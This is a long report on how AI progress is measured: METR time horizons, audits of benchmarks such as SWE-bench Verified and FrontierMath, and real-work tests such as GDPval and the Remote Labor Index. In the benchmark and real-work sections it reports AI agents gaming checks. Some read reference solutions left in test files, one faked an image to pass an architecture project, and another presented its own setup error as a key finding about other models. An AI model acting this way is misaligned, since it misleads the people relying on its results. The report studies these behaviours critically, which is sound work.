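| November 2026 | latest update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The data support the claim that horizons have grown faster since 2023 or 2024 than they did before. But the three headline figures (7 months, 131 days and 3.6 months) don't show that growth sped up before each release, because the tasks changed each time and the first two figures cover different periods. The November rate is also slower than the one METR had already found for models released since 2024.

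Twenty-seven hours is a little over three eight-hour working days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's more generous claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check, and developers find it easiest to use reinforcement learning on such tasks. The November update therefore added some tasks that require judgment. These matter for automating AI research. Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined the pace of AI research inside one company.

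In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks.

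Models showed signs of progress on evaluation design. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", but it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design could apparently pass the bar without being useful. No one can calculate a doubling time from these grades, because the distance between them is unknown. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, a co-author of the report, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

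If skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgment with a delay, the horizon trend is a good early signal of progress in both. Otherwise, horizons could reach months while models still choose poor research questions. One year of improvement on one judgment task is too little evidence to tell which is the case.

### Horizons in other fields

METR has also estimated horizons in fields other than software. These showed similar exponential growth but differed widely in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

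If horizons grow at the same rate in two fields, the field with shorter horizons stays behind the other by a fixed amount of time. Suppose a model's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software. That is a gap of 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every 3.6 months, the field is two years behind. If the field's horizon doubles only every seven months, it will take almost four years to reach software's current level, and software will have moved further ahead by then.

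A single "time horizon" for AI is therefore misleading as a measure of general intelligence. A model with a 27-hour horizon in programming and a 16-minute horizon in another kind of office work has uneven abilities, and its shortest horizons best show how far it is from general intelligence. But evaluators have built their largest set of tasks, which also has the longest tasks, around software.

### The human times

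The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, but they have the weakest data. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole set lacked valid measured times. According to Faisal, the November update also relies mostly on estimates.

In a March post on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) checked its estimates of how long tasks take people against measured times. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. The tasks with the longest estimates are also more likely to have been overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would shorten those horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction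 as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Failed attempts create an error in the other direction. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up, METR records three hours, even though the task would have taken the other two longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

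Measuring human times is slow and expensive because each new set of tasks needs its own study of people. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes using AI models' performance on tasks to predict how long the tasks would take people. This could extend the method to many existing benchmarks, but it weakens the main advantage of a time horizon, which is that human time measures difficulty independently of AI performance. The predictions will also be wrong if the relationship between how hard tasks are for AI and how long they take people changes.

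### The level and the trend

METR's intervals show how uncertain individual horizons are. The table compares its old and new sets of tasks, with all times in minutes.

| Model | Horizon on 170 tasks | Horizon on 228 tasks | Interval on 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
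| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new tasks lowered the estimate for GPT-4 and raised it for the newest models, which made growth look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time falls from 165 days with the old set to 131 with the new one, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR considers the new set an improvement and points out that the new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval, but acknowledges that it has no strict rule for choosing tasks.

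The results became even less stable as models approached the limits of the test. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. METR recalculated the horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and got 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of public machine-learning tasks accounted for almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

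Better performance can also lower a model's headline number, the 50% horizon, because of how METR fits the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which made the fitted slope shallow. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. METR replies that most reasonable alternatives stay inside its published intervals, which is true, but only because the intervals are so wide. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

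The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that varies with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for everyone else and lead METR to underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

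Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. Multiplying the human time by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line.

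GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60, a gain of almost four doublings. Roughly three of those were in the flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder, and probably took much less improvement than they seemed to. This weakens the early part of the trend more than the recent part, because models since 2025 have been moving through lengths where difficulty does rise. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason for caution about longer tasks, since nobody knows how difficulty changes with length between a week and a year.

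### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

The people METR timed knew little about the projects they were working on. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, and says its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job. If an engineer who knows a program can fix a bug in 30 minutes and a newcomer needs 4 hours, METR would call the fix a 4-hour task, but the engineer's employer would save only 30 minutes of work by giving it to an AI.

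METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 factors that make a task "messy", such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources and no clear way to tell whether one has succeeded. Models did worse on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* emphasizes that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. But models had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so the trend could still be informative even if the estimated time horizons were too long.

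Automatic scoring also makes the horizons look longer. METR found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. In one follow-up, described on emptysqua.re, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed automated tests. Some of those fixes might have become acceptable after a round of comments, as human programmers' work often does.

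Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the harshest comparison with real work. Using figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks, he estimated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI acknowledges part of this gap in *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original set.

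The size of Naam's ratios is uncertain because he compared the companies' figures with horizons he inferred from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than with METR's own measurements of the same models. An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one task in six is impossible because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing, the model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 must succeed at 96% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon then drops from 48 minutes to 6, although its ability hasn't changed.

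Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. This is harder to attribute to impossible tasks, because a fixed share of them could shorten every horizon but would not obviously slow growth by that much. Four months at one company is a short record, and employees may have started to delegate harder tasks as the models improved. But if the difference persists, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to how quickly AI is taking on real work.

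### Whether any horizon would amount to AGI

Kwa and colleagues considered this question in an appendix, which emptysqua.re quotes. They assume that an AGI can complete all the tasks human experts can, with a success rate of at least X%. Its X% time horizon must then be infinite, because no task is long enough to bring its success rate below X%. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, the long-term trend will have to become faster than exponential. If it grew tenfold each year, a 27-hour horizon would exceed a 2,000-hour working year in under two years and a 40-year career in about three and a half, but it would still be finite.

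The argument depends on the word "all". No individual expert completes arbitrarily long tasks. Projects that take thousands of working years, such as designing an airliner, need organizations, which divide the work and replace people who leave. To match one person, an AGI would need a horizon no longer than a career. It would need an unlimited horizon only if it had to match everything that groups of people can do.

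The success rate used to define the horizon also matters. A system that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon but no 80% horizon. Few people would call it AGI if it failed at 40% of one-minute tasks. An infinite horizon on METR's tasks would also show nothing about fields those tasks leave out.

A finite horizon could be enough for AGI under a definition based on paid work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. If nearly all jobs consisted of separate pieces that took a newcomer a month or less, a system with a one-month horizon in every field, at the reliability employers expect, could do most jobs. But in many jobs the pieces aren't separate, because what someone learns in January improves their work in June. A system that could do any month's work in isolation might therefore still be a poor employee over a year.

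Evaluators would also struggle to confirm horizons of that length. METR usually collects about four attempts per task, so measuring a single year-long task would take 8,000 hours of skilled work. The results would arrive a year later, and by then models' horizons would have grown tenfold at the current pace.

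## Audits of benchmarks: leaked answers, gaming and ceilings

Time horizons, capability indexes and forecasts of test scores all depend on sound benchmarks. In 2026, auditors found serious faults in some of the most widely quoted benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

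Faults that flatter models can cause a false alarm about AGI. Faults that hide ability can delay a real one.

### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It happens easily when a benchmark consists of public material, because developers train on text from across the web. A contaminated model can give answers it couldn't have worked out, so its score is too high.

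SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in an open-source program and pass tests that it can't see. The original human fixes are public. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required an option with a particular name, which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes.

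OpenAI then looked for contamination systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, official fix and tests, and had it question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the task, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. Each of the three models could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Google's model needed only a task's ID to do so.

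This kind of probe can show that a model has seen a task, but not how many points it gained as a result. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 suspicious tasks from memory, those tasks added 6.2 points to its score. Memory may also have helped with tasks the model could have solved anyway, and nobody has counted those.

### Training aimed at the test

A developer who doesn't have the test questions can still raise a score by training on similar ones. The 76-million-parameter model that got 36% on ARC-AGI-2 is an extreme case, since it could do little else. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model may outscore another only because it has had more practice at the kind of task tested.

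One remedy is "train-before-test", in which evaluators train every model on the task before comparing them. The result can depend heavily on the training examples. MMLU's official training set, for instance, focuses on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The 2026 paper proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set. Equal preparation makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't measure how well a model performs on tasks it wasn't prepared for, which matters more for AGI.

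### Passing without doing the task

Automatic scorers check for evidence of success, such as a program that passes its tests, and an AI agent may produce that evidence without doing the work. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that the company Datacurve had audited existing coding benchmarks and found that agents had passed some tasks by reading a reference solution left in the test files. GPT-6 Astra later found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark, according to Stewart in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

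These exploits inflate scores, and probably also the growth in scores over time, because stronger agents are better at finding loopholes. Finding a loophole takes some skill, but not the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

A weak test can also pass an honest but incomplete solution. OpenAI found such tests in SWE-Bench Pro, the 731-task benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that miss part of the requested work, and others have tests that reject correct solutions.

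The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so a model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most about 70%. At least ten points of the 80.3% therefore came from broken tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Wrong answers in the key

When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, so scores have a ceiling somewhere below 100%. The ceiling barely affects weak models, but it makes progress appear to slow as strong models approach it.

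OpenAI found such a ceiling in SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its older o3 model had not solved consistently, and about 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. Many tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution with any other name for it would fail. If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, but it had little room to rise further.

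Contamination raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so the two errors partly cancel out. Suppose a model solves 405 of the 500 tasks, for a score of 81%, and 31 of these are faulty tasks that it solved from memory. It has solved 374 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. The published score is therefore too low, though the 89% would be too high if the model had memorized fixes for sound tasks.

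In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original version, below the 97.6% that GPT-6 Astra scored in September.

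Errors can also change how models rank. A Stanford team developed a method for finding flawed questions and tried it on nine popular benchmarks, where 84% of the questions it flagged really were flawed. Stanford (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after corrections to one benchmark.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

A benchmark with correct answers and no leaks can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, such as "reasoning". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences to see how often the designers establish construct validity.

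About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its designers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. A narrow test with a broad name usually makes models look more capable than they are, but tests can also make them look less capable. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model can fail on format alone, as some small Qwen models did on MMLU.

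*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks from psychology. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). AI benchmarks do much better on the first check than on the second, since Epoch AI found that scores on benchmarks from different fields correlated almost as strongly as scores on benchmarks from the same field.

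### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks. They measured it by comparing the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is roughly how much that difference would vary by chance. The index is 1 if the models are tied and falls toward 0 as the difference grows relative to SE. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high.

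Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the top and fifth models score 95% and 93% on a test of 400 questions, the index is 0.93 with their formula and 0.24 with the normal one. When they tried the normal formula, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five categories, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. Their method is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

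The index can also be high when the top models are tied at a low score, so models may be stuck on some of the 29 benchmarks rather than close to mastering them.

Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, though the best models have since nearly completed its second version.

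Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly even a very hard test can lose its value. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its questions from experts in many disciplines. In the benchmark's January 2025 paper, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but the model used tools, which makes the two scores hard to compare. The test's makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and now lists the original exam among its "legacy" tests.

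Saturation starts to hide progress well before scores reach 100%. In Amin's data, the top five models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 1.3 points of one another, but their scores on graduate-level science questions spanned 9.1 points.

### What solved questions can still show

In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tried to judge models from transcripts of questions the models had answered correctly, including their reasoning and use of tools. Models with the same score may still differ in ability, just as two students can both get full marks while one works through the problems easily and the other makes false starts.

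The team used older benchmark results to imitate saturation:

1. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as a reference for judging the next.
2. They called a question saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly.
3. They collected the new models' transcripts for these questions, keeping only those with correct answers.
4. They estimated each new model's ability from the transcripts, then compared this with its measured ability on the harder questions (using item response theory).

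The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares a new model's transcript with an older model's. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. This is the fivefold improvement in the paper's abstract, but squaring exaggerates the gain. The typical error fell by a little more than half, from about 1.17 units to 0.51. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it predicted that every new model would be only as good as the average model from the previous half-year. A baseline that extrapolated the usual rate of improvement would probably have done better.

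The improvement was clear in coding and cybersecurity but not statistically significant in mathematics or science. Other methods, such as scoring each transcript on its own or measuring features like its length, did much worse. Pairwise judging also beat the baseline on six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though their reasoning was hidden. This matters because companies often don't release their models' reasoning, and hiding it multiplied the error by roughly three or more in three of the four fields.

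The method failed on the first reasoning models. When the researchers used models from late 2024 to judge mathematical ability in early 2025, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models. The estimates for the reasoning models were too low by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest form of item response theory, an error of 2.5 units would mean, for example, predicting a 20% chance of solving a problem when the true chance is 75%. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the squared error.

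This is a serious weakness in an early-warning method. The judge learns from existing models how transcripts relate to ability, and a new kind of training can change that relationship. Forecasters can already do fairly well by extending the trend while progress is steady, so a warning is most useful when the trend breaks. In early 2025 the method missed such a break and made the new models look ordinary. Evaluators could guard against this by keeping some unsolved questions to check the estimates against, but that would require a benchmark that isn't fully saturated.

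### Ability that a test setup hides

A capable model can still score low on a sound benchmark if the evaluator runs the test badly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and settings. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

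Limits on how long a model can think can matter more. In early 2025, OpenAI gave two FrontierMath scores for its o3-mini model, one no higher than 10% and the other at least 25%. Epoch AI's test gave 11%, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The commenter had seen the reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and in it the model caught many of its own mistakes. FrontierMath now allows a million tokens per problem, but a model that reaches 660,000 has to submit an answer in its next message, even if it was about to find the right one.

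A high score on an old public benchmark may come from leaks, practice or loopholes, so it is weak evidence that a model could do unfamiliar work. A low score on a new and difficult test shows only what the model managed under one setup. Ceilings and tight limits seem the greater danger for early warning of AGI. People tend to discover inflated scores when a model attempts real work, but they may not notice hidden ability until someone finds a better way to use the model.

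### Remedies

Private questions make leaks less likely, but models can still improve until they saturate the test. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, though only four benchmarks in their sample were private. It also matters who can see the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

Fresh questions protect better against contamination, especially if nobody knows the answers yet. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 from a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to submit a proof that a computer can check, so grading doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

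Epoch AI records that people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68. The difference doesn't measure how much ability the budget hid, because the 17 include problems that Astra didn't solve. Each published solution can end up in later models' training data, so the test will gradually lose its protection against leaked answers. Replacing it will be expensive. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker agrees that benchmarks cost more to build as AI gets better, but expects the results to become more valuable too.

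Outside verification can catch misleading claims and confirm honest ones. When Epoch AI repeated companies' own tests on GPQA Diamond, it got 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had put at 86.4%, and 51.3% for Mistral Large, which its developer had put at 48.6%. Chance could explain both differences. Repeating a test doesn't reveal faults in its questions, so in October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which labels benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

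AI can make such audits cheaper but can't yet replace human reviewers. OpenAI's AI-assisted review of SWE-Bench Pro classified 200 tasks as broken, while the company's engineers found 249.

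## Real work and observed effects

Even a benchmark with private questions and a correct answer key tests only what its designers could turn into questions. Some evaluators therefore give AI systems work that clients or employers once paid people to do, and ask experts whether the result is good enough. Other researchers measure what changes when people use AI in their jobs, including AI development.

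### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A model gets the same instructions and files as the professional and must produce a finished document, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Another expert in the field then compares the model's document with the professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work at least as good.

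In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model scored just under 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of finished work, and that scores were rising at a roughly steady rate. A model as good as the professionals would win or tie at least half the time, so a score above 50% suggests that the model matches them on tasks of this kind. Such a score doesn't show that the model could hold the job, because much of a job is working out what needs doing. The public part of the test has only 220 tasks, or five per occupation, so one task changes an occupation's score by 20 points.

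By 2026 the leading models scored around 80% or more on the public tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written tasks to AI developers, compared these scores with results on new tasks it had kept private.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
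| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 goes from last place to first. Some developers may have tuned their models more closely to the public tasks. That seems more likely than the new tasks being harder, which would not obviously lower Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by twice as many points as Fable 5's. Mercor has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

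### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, the benchmark's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

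Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that in the first results the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on two (0.8%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reports a best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

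US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, and 新智元 reports its rate at that point as 16.1%. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would still have been 14.6%, well ahead of the next model.

Part of the rise comes from how the newer tests were run. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that this review improved the results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

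AI judges also overrate AI work. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do badly. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress but not measure how much work AI can do.

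The Center also looked for time horizons in these results and found none, because success rates did not fall as projects got longer. The models fail at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This is direct evidence against extending METR's software horizons to work in general. It isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 15 projects, too few to show a gradual decline.

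### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, has also tested models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standards they apply to staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Mantell and Stewart reported in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that six models had attempted 11 tasks that month, and that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

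Hong and her co-authors warn that reaching 65% of the quality does not mean being 65% of the way to automation, because the remaining items may be the hardest. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee would have had to notice the mistake, discard the finding and repeat the experiment.

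A fairly small improvement can therefore take an AI's work on a task from useless to good enough for automation. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Results on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, show a similar pattern. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 scored highest but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person would find by combining several documents.

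In November, Hong tested six recent models and found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two of Anthropic's models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so having them check their own work would not have solved these problems.

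GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under the index's formula, a gap between those two scores on a single benchmark corresponds to about 4 index points if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 11 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. That is four to ten months of progress at the recent rate. An employer choosing between the two models by their index scores would have missed this difference.

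This is probably because the index draws mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check and gives little weight to open-ended office work.

Another test of professional work puts the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks, despite doing badly at software engineering. They criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and instead cover 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. This is a sensible way to track AI's largest effects, but it makes GDPx a worse measure of generality because it leaves out ordinary fields such as government and real estate. Epoch's test is also limited because it comes from one small employer, so neither ranking shows which model is closer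 to AGI.

Software has the largest supply of automatic tests, and these also overstate how much finished work AI can do. The follow-up to METR's time-horizon study found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. If the same share held for a model whose fixes pass 80% of the time, only about 40% of its fixes could be added to the program without further changes.

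### What programmers produce with AI

Tests of finished work don't measure what happens when people and AI work together. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source programs they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI, because developers might otherwise have saved it for easy tasks and made it look more helpful than it was. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

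The 19% figure is out of date because it was measured with tools from early 2025. METR started a second trial to measure what had changed but couldn't complete it, because many developers relied on AI so much that they refused to work without it, which left no proper comparison group. Bowley criticizes posts that cite this work as proof of an 18% gain, since METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable.

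Refusals of this kind probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for a third of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 17% of the developer's time. But if the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Later studies use records of ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply broken, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much value, since developers with a target to meet can split one change into two.

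Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along the chain. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A simple model of bottlenecks can reproduce this difference. If coding takes a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases grows by a factor of

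1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Speeding up 36% of the work (f) by a factor of 2.8 (s) multiplies total output by 1.3, which matches the 30% rise. If coding is half of the work, even instant coding can only double the output.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a related point about AI companies, where the amount of code has grown much faster than this. A team that can produce code easily will write programs that were not worth the trouble before, such as quick trials of doubtful ideas, so the amount of code can grow eightfold while research speeds up much less. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) describes OpenAI's report that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The same caution applies to that figure, because it measures how much the agents work, and the value of the work depends on what the company does with it.

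### The pace of research at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

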